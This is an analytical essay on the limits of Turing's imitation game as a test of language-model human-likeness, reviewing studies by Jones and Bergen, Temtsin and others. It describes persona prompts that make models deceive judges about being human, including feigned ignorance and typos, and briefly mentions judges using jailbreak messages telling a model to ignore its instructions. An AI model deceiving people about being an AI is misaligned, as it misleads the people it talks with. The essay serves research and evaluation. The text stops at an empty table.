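# Why Turing's imitation game is a weak test of human-likeness in language models

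## The imitation game and what it is taken to measure

The imitation game, better known as the Turing test, is a text-only game in which a judge tries to tell a human from a machine posing as one. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, and most of the argument since then has been about thought and intelligence. Researchers now also use the game to measure how human-like large language models are. These are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. This narrower use assumes that a game about passing for human measures how human a machine's conversation is. Most of the experiments that test this assumption date from 2025 and 2026, but the doubts are much older, and some stem from the way Turing set up the game.

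### Turing's rules

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes the game with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator types questions to both and at the end must say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, so he may well describe a woman's haircut if asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can also claim that he is the truthful one.

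Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as before. The machine may deceive as freely as the man did. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness (the player whose identity is in doubt) is asked to do a sum, waits about 30 seconds, and gives an answer that is off by a hundred.

Turing left it unclear what the machine is supposed to pose as. If it simply takes over the man's part, it should pose as a woman, yet a few pages later Turing has a man play B, the role first given to the woman. Hayes and Ford, in their 1995 polemic *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, took the original wording literally and approved of it, because a judge who is looking for a woman is not watching for a machine. Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004) argues against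 that reading, partly from later remarks in which Turing has the machine pretend to be a man. Nearly everyone since Turing has run the test as human against machine. But Copeland also holds that the game in which a man imitates a woman still has a use in scoring, since it supplies the error rate that the machine has to match. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, a survey of the debate's first 50 years, explain that this comparison would be fair because the man and the machine are both pretending to be something they are not.

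Two years later, Turing described a simpler version in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). A jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions a single witness, which is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Each jury judges many times. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not specify what proportion.

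Modern experiments use both three-party and two-party games, and their scores mean different things. In the three-party game, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must decide which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it, and blind guessing gives 50%. In the two-party game, the judge talks to only one participant, so a trusting judge can call everyone human. A machine's score therefore means little unless we know how often the same judges called actual humans human.

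### A forecast that became a pass mark

Most people associate the test with a figure of 70% after five minutes, which comes from a prediction that Turing introduced with "I believe". He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He made other predictions alongside it, including how much storage such a computer would have. Turing's rules contain no time limit and no 70% threshold, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Even Hayes and Ford treat the forecast as a requirement and misstate it, writing that Turing asked for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time in ten-minute conversations. The forecast implied success about 30% of the time in five-minute ones. Turing was far more cautious in the 1952 broadcast,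 where he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

There is no official pass mark, so organisers have chosen their own. Some treat Turing's forecast as a rule and pass a machine if it fools judges 30% of the time. Others use 50%, the rate expected by chance. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its silver medal for a program that could fool half the judges in a three-party game, and no program ever won it. Most recent experiments with language models also use 50%. A third threshold, based on Copeland's reading, is the success rate of men posing as women, which Temtsin and colleagues revived for their experiment.

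An invented case shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose judges play 100 three-party games and pick the machine as the human in 44 of them. The win rate, *p*, is 44%. Its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of games:

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.10

So the result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 34% to 54%. (The formula treats the games as independent. If the same judges play several games each, the real margin will usually be wider.)

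| Pass mark | Verdict on 44 wins in 100 games |
|---|---|
| Judges are right no more than 70% of the time | Pass: they were right 56% of the time |
| Judges pick the machine at least half the time | Fail |
| The win rate does not differ significantly from 50% | Pass: 50% lies inside the margin of error |
| The machine fools judges as often as men posing as women do | Pass if the men managed 40 in 100, fail if they managed 50 |

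The machine and the conversations are the same in every row.

### Failing to find a difference

In practice, "indistinguishable from a human" usually means meeting the statistical mark in the table, no significant difference from 50%. Hayes and Ford point out that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference. Nobody can specify how hard the judges should have looked, or what they would have found had they looked differently. Their example comes from the original game. Sociolinguistic studies had found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, writing "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would write "red". A judge who knows this will catch men whom another judge would miss. If a player passes, we can't tell from the score alone whether the imitation was good or the judge did not know what to ask.

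Inattentive judges make this worse, because a judge who guesses at random gives the machine a 50% win rate, the score that counts as a pass. Even a machine that careful judges catch four times out of five, a win rate of 20%, could "pass" with the same 44%. This would happen if only a fifth of the judges were careful and the rest guessed at random, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%.

Small samples similarly make the test easier to pass. If judges pick the machine in only 8 of 25 games, its win rate of 32% still does not differ significantly from chance at the usual 5% level. To show that two things are alike, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough games to rule it out.

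Experimenters can partly guard against inattentive judges by including a weak program that any careful judge should catch. If judges catch it, they were probably paying attention. A win rate far above 50% is also evidence that judges aren't just guessing. Judges who pick the machine as the human three times out of four are telling the two witnesses apart but labelling them the wrong way round. A mistaken idea of how humans write could cause this, which is a different problem from guessing.

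Hayes and Ford also object that the game can test only for complete success, because a man who seemed unfeminine in 10% of what he said would nearly always lose. That is too strong for the way experimenters now score the game, since a rise in win rate from 20% to 40% shows some progress. But the win rate measures only how well a machine fools people, and two machines that both win 40% of the time may have quite different flaws.

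### When judges take a human for a machine

Hayes and Ford report that some judges at the Loebner Prize rated a woman as a machine. She had produced long, well-written, informative paragraphs, and the judges apparently thought that people don't do that.

The case separates two meanings of "human-like". Perceived human-likeness is how often people take a system's output for a human's. Measured human-likeness is how closely the output matches human output on stated features, whatever judges believe. The woman scored badly with those judges on perceived human-likeness. Her paragraphs may have been longer than most people's chat messages, but she was human, so an accurate measurement would have to count them as human writing. Researchers call mistaking a human for a machine the confederate effect, after the contest's name for its hidden human players. The effect is a problem for anyone who treats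 the game as a measure of human-likeness, because the game can give the wrong result for humans, the one case where the right result is already known.

A machine can also exploit judges' reliance on surface cues, the features of form they use to guess who wrote a text. One Loebner Prize-winning program sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Faking these errors made the program type more like a human but did not change the rest of its conversation.

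### Easily fooled, and then not

The best-known evidence that people are easy to fool is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and used them to form remarks or questions, much as a psychotherapist might reflect a patient's words. It had almost no information about the world, yet some users believed they were talking to a person. The tendency to see understanding in such output is now called the ELIZA effect. Jason Hutchens, who wrote the program that won the Loebner Prize in 1996, reached a similar conclusion in an article on how to pass the test "by cheating". In a passage that appears on a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, he wrote that fooling people "can be very easy to achieve".

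Fooling people became harder, at least with the same tricks. Hayes and Ford note that by the time of the Loebner contests, judges unmasked many programs at the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA. The judges had learned what a machine sounded like, though the programs were no less human than ELIZA had been. People's expectations come from the machines they have already met, so calling them gullible isn't quite right, and a verdict from 1966 is not on the same scale as one from 1991.

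The psychologist Robert French argued instead that the game is too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers agree to certify that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test. French argued that the imitation game, similarly, can certify only "culturally-oriented human intelligence", and that an intelligent machine that has not lived a human life will lose.

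French described how an interrogator could reliably tell the human from the machine. She first polls a group of people on 50 to 100 questions, such as how plausible "Flugly" would be, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. During the game she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the polled average as the human. People's answers depend on a web of half-conscious associations (ugly, snugly, cuddly) that French thought no programmer could write down. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a fairly simple algorithm could answer such questions without a body or a childhood. French's rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), disputes that statistics about which words appear together are enough.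 Language models have learned from far more text than Turney's program had, so French's 1990 claim that such answers require lived experience looks weaker now than it did then.

French's point is a serious objection to the game as a test of *intelligence*, but it is closer to a recommendation of the game as a test of human-likeness. French did call the game a very powerful means of probing human-like cognition. That power comes from the poll, which lets the interrogator compare both witnesses with a measured human profile. Judges in actual experiments usually have only a hunch about how a person would answer. Cultural differences are also still a problem when testing for human-likeness, since a human from another culture might be as far from the polled average as a machine is. French avoided this by assuming that the judge and both witnesses share a culture.

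Eugene Goostman, the program behind the most famous claim of a pass, did without that assumption. Three programmers developed the chatbot in 2001, and it posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who wrote English as a second language. At an event at the Royal Society in London in 2014, 33% of the judges took it for a human. Because this was above 30%, the organisers announced that a machine had passed, and an account on OpenMind, a website of popular essays, still describes the event that way. Measured against chance, 33% is a clear failure. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, judged the results not significantly different from earlier ones at the Loebner Prize.

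Goostman's persona as a Ukrainian teenager matters more than its percentage score. Judges would count clumsy grammar, a missed reference or a change of subject against an educated adult native speaker, but they roughly expect these from a Ukrainian teenager. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the character made the jury more tolerant. It lowered the standard the program had to meet without improving its conversation. This was arguably within the rules, since Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use all sorts of tricks, and Proudfoot takes that to include posing as a foreigner. A defender of the game can fairly say that Goostman used a legitimate tactic and still lost. But the score is still a poor measure of human-likeness, because the same program with a different biography would probably have scored differently.

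### Three charges and what would settle them

One charge against the imitation game is that its result depends on what judges expect human and machine language to look like. Goostman and the misjudged woman at the Loebner Prize are anecdotal evidence for this. Better evidence would be an experiment in which the same model wins or loses depending on the character it plays or who judges it, or one in which judges rely on cues that don't indicate whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The charge would weaken if different groups of judges reached similar verdicts, and if the cues they used did distinguish human text from machine text.

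Nobody can tell from a pass or a fail which human traits a machine has and which it lacks. Evidence for this criticism would be a model that judges accept as human although its output measurably differs from human output, or two models with similar scores but different shortcomings. The criticism would be much weaker if win rates tracked measured traits closely enough for researchers to infer the traits from the score.

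Every new model needs a new round of human judges. Temtsin and colleagues concede that the field's pace will require regular re-testing. This is a strong objection if results for one model poorly predict results for the next, and if recruiting judges takes so long that the model is out of use before the verdict arrives. An automatic judge that reproduced human verdicts, including on models it had not been exposed to before, would largely answer the objection.

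## The San Diego experiments: how a prompt and a pool of judges change the verdict

The best-known evidence that a language model can win the three-party game comes from experiments that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at UC San Diego. They released their first results in March 2025 and a journal version, which added a longer game, in May 2026. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when its prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) gave it a character to play, and in 36% when the prompt only told it to pass for human.

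The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology students at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. The judge saw a split screen with a human on one side and a machine on the other, and sent the first message in both conversations. Players could send only one message at a time, of no more than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that judges could not identify it by its speed. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. Nobody told judges whether they were right. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each witness.

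The machine was one of six. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, each played with and without a persona prompt, the instructions that supplied the character. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only without the prompt. The sixth was ELIZA, the keyword program from 1966, which any attentive judge should recognize as a machine.

### Two pools of judges

| System | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, overall | Games |
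|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Every system did better with the online judges than with the students. The gap is widest for Llama, at about 20 points both with and without the persona. There were more games with the persona, and the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The systems rank in nearly the same order in both groups, though.

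Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, provided that the judges catch ELIZA. By that rule, GPT-4.5 and Llama without the persona both pass online and fail among the students. GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games online and 18 of 65 among the students. Jones and Bergen give the online passes little weight, and conclude that the models did not robustly pass without the persona. GPT-4.5's online pass also depended on the small number of games, since it would have failed with twice as many games at the same 42% win rate.

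Jones and Bergen suggest that the students were harder to fool because they had more in common with the human witness, and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, while the online judges more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

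Each pool supplied both the judges and the human witnesses, so the experiment can't show whether the students were better judges or their fellow students were easier to recognise as human. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent relationship with accuracy across the two pools, so these traits wouldn't help predict how a third group would do.

### What the persona prompt did

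The persona prompt told the model to pose as an introverted 19-year-old who knew a lot about internet culture, and to use slang, keep its replies very short, leave off full stops and not know very much. The plain prompt left out this advice on how to seem human, but still told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts included the game's instructions, recent news and some facts that the human players would share, such as that term's psychology courses.

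*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reprints an earlier prompt in the same style that better shows the detail involved. It was the most successful prompt in a public two-party game they ran online. It describes someone young and "kind of sassy" who types mostly in lowercase, misspells words out of haste, is bad at maths and never writes a full sentence where a word or two will do. It also forbids dated slang such as "chilling" and warns against overusing modern slang.

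The researchers found such prompts by trying them on judges. In the 2023 game, GPT-4's success ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, although the lowest figure comes from only 18 games. For the controlled two-party experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen revised the most successful prompt after studying transcripts and verdicts. Before the three-party games, they tried five prompts on seven models and kept the persona that performed best. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model *can* pass, but it fits the prompt to what judges already believe about how people type. A high score therefore partly reflects a successful search for a prompt that matches those beliefs.

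Other results from the same group also vary with the prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones found that people reading transcripts of earlier games took GPT-4o for a human 84%, 64% or 30% of the time, depending on its prompt. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the 2024 paper, report 77% for GPT-4o with a persona in the two-party game. Without a persona, the same model got 21% in the three-party game, but that comparison changes both the format and the prompt, and nobody in San Diego tested GPT-4o with a persona in the three-party game. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about models that imitate particular people, describes the San Diego results as "strongly prompt-dependent".

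A change of style could move GPT-4.5 by 37 points because four replies of a few words each contain very little text, so style is a large part of what a judge has to go on. Language models usually write in complete, correct and polite sentences, and people have learned to recognise this. Rathi and colleagues' readers gave perfect grammar, formality and excessive politeness as reasons for calling a witness a machine, and the persona prompt removes most of that. Its other instructions probably helped too, since short replies leave less room for a slip, and a teenager who doesn't know much has an excuse for not answering a hard question.

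Because the prompt changed all of these things together, the three-party experiment can't show how much of the gain came from style alone. The nearest thing to a direct test is a small side experiment from 2023, in which Jones and Bergen altered only the number of spelling and grammar errors that a prompt asked for:

| Prompt | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic character | 20% of 90 games (no errors) | 24% of 90 games (few) |
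| Casual character, first version | 12% of 16 games (some) | 39% of 90 games (many) |
| Casual character, second version | 35% of 57 games (few) | 50% of 854 games (some) |

In all three comparisons, more errors went with more success. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second depends on a handful of games, but the third is more convincing. If it is right, a few extra typos raised success by about 15 points, even though the judges were supposed to be looking for a mind.

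The model still matters. The persona that raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points raised Llama's by only 18. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 50% with the casual prompt, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored only 14% with it, in 28 games. The 2024 experiment makes this less clear, because GPT-3.5 scored 50% and GPT-4 scored 54% with much the same prompt, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Jones and Bergen deny that dependence on a prompt undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI, and developers could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good replies to the claim that GPT-4.5 didn't really pass, but they don't show how human-like it is. Its score was 36% or 73% depending on a page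 of instructions, and a different page might give another score.

Jones and Bergen consider the plain prompt's failure significant because the models could behave in a way that judges found human but didn't work out on their own how to do so. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen distinguishes the ability to appear human-like from the ability to figure out what that takes. Judges who see only the finished performance can't tell which ability they are scoring, or who worked out how to appear human.

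### What judges asked and what they went by

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves. The San Diego judges mostly chatted. Jones and Bergen classified the conversations and found small talk in 61% of games, with questions about the witness's day, job or personal details. In half the games judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, checked its awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.)

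The judges who did best hit random keys, typed nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried any of this. These tactics may have worked because they were unlike the conversations the models had learned from, or skilful judges may have been more likely to try them. Jones and Bergen didn't assign strategies at random, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

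Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. In the 2023 game, by contrast, judges who tested a witness's humour or human experiences were among the most accurate, and in the 2024 experiment those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The comparison is loose because the formats and models differ and the findings are all correlations. Jones and Bergen offer an obvious explanation for the later result, which is that models are trained on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face and can easily describe it. Judges may therefore keep asking a question after it has stopped separating humans from machines.

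When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27% of cases), noting for example that a witness "had a typo". Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges could only say that one of the two witnesses felt right. Style was also the most common reason in the earlier two-party studies, at 35% in 2023 and 43% in 2024.

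*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of individual personalities, cautions that the reasons judges give suggest style played a dominant role but don't establish that it caused their verdicts. The spelling experiment gives some independent support for style's role, since the success rate changed when the errors did. Even so, judges who say "it had a typo" may have decided on other grounds and looked for a justification when they had to give one on the form.

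Judges were most often right when their reasons concerned how directly a witness handled questions or what it didn't know. One judge picked the human because the witness didn't know something that "any AI should know". Turing's imagined machine only had to fake arithmetic mistakes, but a language model has to conceal much broader knowledge. It must be told to say that it has never heard of a certain battle or chemical compound, which a person unfamiliar with the subject would say without instruction.

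The persona prompt included instructions to appear ignorant. Ignorance was a good sign of a human across all the games, but half of them involved older systems or models without the persona, which had no such instructions. Jones and Bergen don't report how well the sign worked against the persona models alone. It probably worked less well, and a judge who relied on it would do worse as more models were given such instructions. Bergen told the university that the models were winning by making the kinds of mistakes a human would.

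### The same score for ELIZA and GPT-4o

ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, a difference too small to be meaningful with about 130 games each. Yet GPT-4o writes fluently about almost anything and can follow what the other person is saying, while ELIZA soon loses track of any conversation.

ELIZA won games in 2025 because it was so unlike ChatGPT. Many of the judges who chose it explained that it didn't behave like an AI. They found it sarcastic, or, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude." At first sight the result resembles the ELIZA effect, but that term describes the 1960s program's users, some of whom credited it with understanding them. Jones and Bergen allow that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive.

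The judges who identified ELIZA as a machine probably had different reasons from those who identified GPT-4o. In the 2024 experiment, people who identified ELIZA mostly said its responses were unnatural and showed a lack of awareness of context. Those who identified GPT-4 said that its persona was forced, that it was too informal or that it lacked personality. A developer who knew only that a system had scored 22% couldn't tell whether to improve its ability to follow a conversation or make its persona less forced.

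GPT-4o is the more human-like of the two by any sensible measure of conversational ability. Researchers who use win rates to track how human-like models are becoming need the rates below 50% to be informative too, but here a program that can't hold a conversation got the same rate as a model that holds one too well. Defenders of the game might answer that both systems failed and that it was never meant to grade failures, which is fair if the only question is whether a machine passes.

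### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is a short conversation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and did not let judges stop early. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again. GPT-5's lead over the humans is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Llama's could easily be due to chance.

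The results are consistent with the extra time helping judges modestly or not at all, but they rule out that tripling the time is enough for ordinary online judges to expose the models. GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored with online judges, but that gap could come from the change of model instead of the extra time. Llama and ELIZA allow a better comparison, because both played online participants at both lengths. Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%, though neither drop is statistically significant by itself. Within the five-minute games, judges who talked for longer did better against Llama but, strangely, worse against ELIZA. Within the 15-minute games, the number of messages made no difference.

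The replication left out the student judges, who were harder to fool. In five-minute games, they had judged Llama with the persona to be human only 45% of the time. A longer game with students would have been a more demanding test, since they could have used the extra time to ask about life on campus, but Jones and Bergen did not run one.

### Were the judges guessing?

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention. Judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games and 83% of the 15-minute ones, so they were not just guessing.

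The ELIZA check rules out a pool in which every judge guesses, but many of the verdicts could still have been guesses. If attentive judges always identified ELIZA as the machine and the rest guessed at random, ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that 46% of all verdicts were guesses. That is an upper limit, because some judges had a reason for choosing ELIZA. About a quarter of the judges failed to spot this simple program, and in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) take that as a sign that something was wrong with the set-up.

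How much this matters depends on the score. Guessing can't have lifted GPT-4.5 to 73%. If 46% of the verdicts really were coin tosses, the attentive judges must have picked GPT-4.5 over the human about 93% of the time:

0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 93% ≈ 73%

Guessing could have made the difference between failing and passing for GPT-4.5 without the persona. Based on ELIZA's 27% win rate among the online judges, up to 55% of their verdicts could have been guesses. In that case, the model's win rate, 42% among all online judges, could have been only about a third among those who were paying attention.

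ELIZA is also an easy test of attention, because someone can notice that a program keeps turning their words into questions and still miss subtler differences between a person and a modern model. Jones and Bergen conceded in 2024 that a critic could always ask for a harder baseline. Their later study included one, GPT-4o without a persona, and judges caught it just as often as ELIZA, which strengthens the case that they were paying attention. The judges could evidently recognise the usual manner of a language model, but it is less clear whether they could recognise anything else about one.

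### Tricks, gullibility and the judge's idea of a human

Jones and Bergen accept that judges' attention to style gives some support to the suspicion that the persona models won with superficial tricks. But they argue that although a model can fail for superficial reasons, it can't succeed on tricks alone, because the three-party game sets it against a real person every time. To reach 50%, it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets.

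The human rival protects the test against surface tricks if judges weigh up everything the two witnesses write, but not if they go by a single cue. If a judge believes that machines use full stops and people don't, a model that leaves them off will beat any human who uses them, whatever else either of them writes.

But typos and slang would hardly be enough for a program that couldn't hold a conversation. GPT-3.5's 14% with the casual prompt in 2023 suggests this, although its 50% a year later does not. The most reasonable reading is that a model must be fairly fluent before style can help it pass as human, and that once several models are that fluent, style can strongly affect which of them do best.

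Jones and Bergen ask how a machine could seem more human than people. They answer that the test measures human-likeness only indirectly, through how well a witness fits the judge's internal model of a human or how badly it fits the judge's model of an AI. They expect results to shift as judges' ideas of humans and AIs change. They wonder whether the human witnesses would have caught up with GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, people could raise their own scores for being human by playing a part.

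Rahimov and colleagues, who defend the test, argue that a machine beating humans shows the experiment was badly run, because judges who are right less than half the time can't be doing what the game requires. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two humans competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer one of them consistently, and a machine could likewise outdo most people. That explains how a score of 73% is possible, but it also means that a higher score doesn't imply a closer resemblance to people, since a machine that resembled them perfectly would win half the time.

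The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, dismissed the result when the first version came out. Marcus had long held that the game tests "human gullibility" rather than intelligence, and he saw GPT-4.5's slangy introvert as a successor to Eugene Goostman. He thought both exploited people's readiness to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. Marcus made the same case at a meeting at the Royal Society in October 2025. According to Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the same audience that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool.

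Marcus is right about the persona, which helped GPT-4.5 seem human in roughly the way that posing as a Ukrainian child helped Goostman. But he goes too far when he writes that without a persona ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA". The two-point gap between ELIZA and GPT-4o is noise, and GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 36% to ELIZA's 23%.

Gullibility also fails to explain the judges' choices, because in the three-party game both witnesses claim to be human and the judge has to disbelieve one. Judges who fell for human mannerisms wherever they saw them would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4.5 to an actual human three times out of four, or to reject ELIZA in 77% of games. The judges did distinguish between witnesses, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human because they had the wrong idea of how a person or a machine writes. This weakens the game as a measure of human-likeness, and teaching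 judges to be more suspicious would not necessarily fix it, since they were already suspicious, often of the human.

Better judges might change the verdict. Marcus complains that the bar was low, since fooling many people for a few minutes is far from fooling a trained judge for hours. Rahimov and colleagues, who defend the test, make similar complaints. In the San Diego experiments, participants switched between judging and being judged, read the instructions for both roles together, took no comprehension quiz, and earned no bonus for a correct verdict. Rahimov and colleagues gave each person a single role, added a quiz, and paid both the judge and the human witness a bonus when the judge was right. Conversations ran to 14 messages in the same five minutes. Under these conditions, an off-the-shelf model failed, though it had passed in a two-minute, two-party chat. The two versions differed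 in so many ways that it is unclear which change made the model fail.

The 15-minute games at least partly addressed the complaint about time. Jones and Bergen leave the other complaints to future work, including games of an hour or more, rewards for accuracy, expert judges, and practice with feedback to see whether people can learn to tell humans from models.

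## The Canterbury experiment: an untimed game with the opposite result

The San Diego games were timed, but Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand ran 37 three-party games in a laboratory with no time limit. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI announced in late 2023, and judges identified it in 36 of the 37 games. The paper first appeared in January 2025, two months before the San Diego group released its own three-party results, and its latest version dates from August 2026.

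In another 37 games, no machine took part. A man posed as a woman, a woman answered as herself, and the judge had to work out which was which, as in the game that opens Turing's 1950 paper. Judges got it right only 16 times. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two games, but the abstract and the table of results agree that the machine was the one judges caught.)

Thirty-seven games are enough to show that GPT-4-Turbo failed this test. It won one of them (3%), and the upper end of the exact 95% interval is about 14%, below a pass mark of either 30% or 50%. At most about one in twenty of the judges' verdicts could have been guesses, compared with almost half in San Diego by the same reasoning.

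### A man as the yardstick

Judges were wrong 57% of the time with the man and 3% of the time with the machine, so the machine failed badly by Turing's comparison.

When a machine passes, ELIZA helps answer sceptics by showing that the judges could have caught an imitator. When a machine fails, sceptics need evidence that an imitator could have won, which the men's 21 wins provide. Those wins show that even unlimited questioning in a quiet laboratory doesn't expose every pretence. But they can't rule out a giveaway that arises only when a machine is playing, such as an odd rhythm to its replies.

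It is less clear what the men's score measures. Sixteen correct verdicts out of 37 is about what guessing would produce. The men may have been skilled imitators, or people's typed answers may seldom reveal their sex, in which case a man would win half his games without trying. Hayes and Ford's example of colour words assumed that the answers would contain clues a knowledgeable judge could find. If there are few such clues, the men's score will be near 50% for reasons unrelated to machines, and Turing's comparison will use the same benchmark as Jones and Bergen.

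The test is also imprecise with so few games. The margin of error on the men's 57% is about 16 points either way, which is small enough to tell them apart from a machine that wins 3% of its games, but not from one that wins 47%. An experimenter would need nearly 400 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap.

In *Who are you?*, a University of Illinois team gave the human impostor and the machine the same task. Judges chatted with two players and had to decide which was one of the paper's authors, whom they knew. In some rounds the author played against a machine that drew on ten years of the author's messages. In others the machine played against a friend of the author, who was also imitating the author. Judges chose the machine over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the machine in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly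 from chance. The comparison is still fairer than Canterbury's, where posing as a woman and posing as a human may not be equally hard. But it measures likeness to one individual, and a machine could do badly at that while resembling people in general.

### Does a longer game help the judge?

The Canterbury games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and those with the man about 24. Judges spent longer on the game in which they did worse, but this doesn't mean the extra time made them do worse. They could stop whenever they liked, and a judge who had spotted the machine had little reason to go on.

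Temtsin and colleagues found that duration did not predict accuracy. Only one verdict in the machine games was wrong, so accuracy there barely varied. The finding is too weak to show that extra time is useless, but it also doesn't support Rahimov and colleagues, who cite the Canterbury result as evidence that longer conversations give judges more to go on. They also describe an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 games, even though the games lasted only about seven minutes.

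Measuring the effect of time would require an experimenter to set the length of the game and keep everything else the same. The San Diego games with Llama and ELIZA come closest. Their win rates fell by an average of about 10 points between five and fifteen minutes, with more weight given to the more precise figure and a margin of error of about 8 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the games took place in separate studies and each judge played several. Still, the best available guess is that tripling the time helps the judge, but by far less than the 70 points that separate GPT-4-Turbo in Canterbury from GPT-4.5 in San Diego.

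Older work found a smaller effect. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges recognised humans only very slightly better as conversations grew longer. Length made a more noticeable difference when both speakers were copies of GPT-3 Curie, a small early model. That makes sense if extra time mainly exposes a program that loses track of the conversation. Judges may also not want more time, since when the Illinois team allowed twenty minutes in a pilot study, they consistently decided within ten.

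The longest games had the opposite result to Canterbury's. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), judges did no better than chance in Finnish-language games that had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The table compares these results with those of other three-party games, ordered by game length.

| Experiment | Time | Model and style | Judges right |
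|---|---|---|---|
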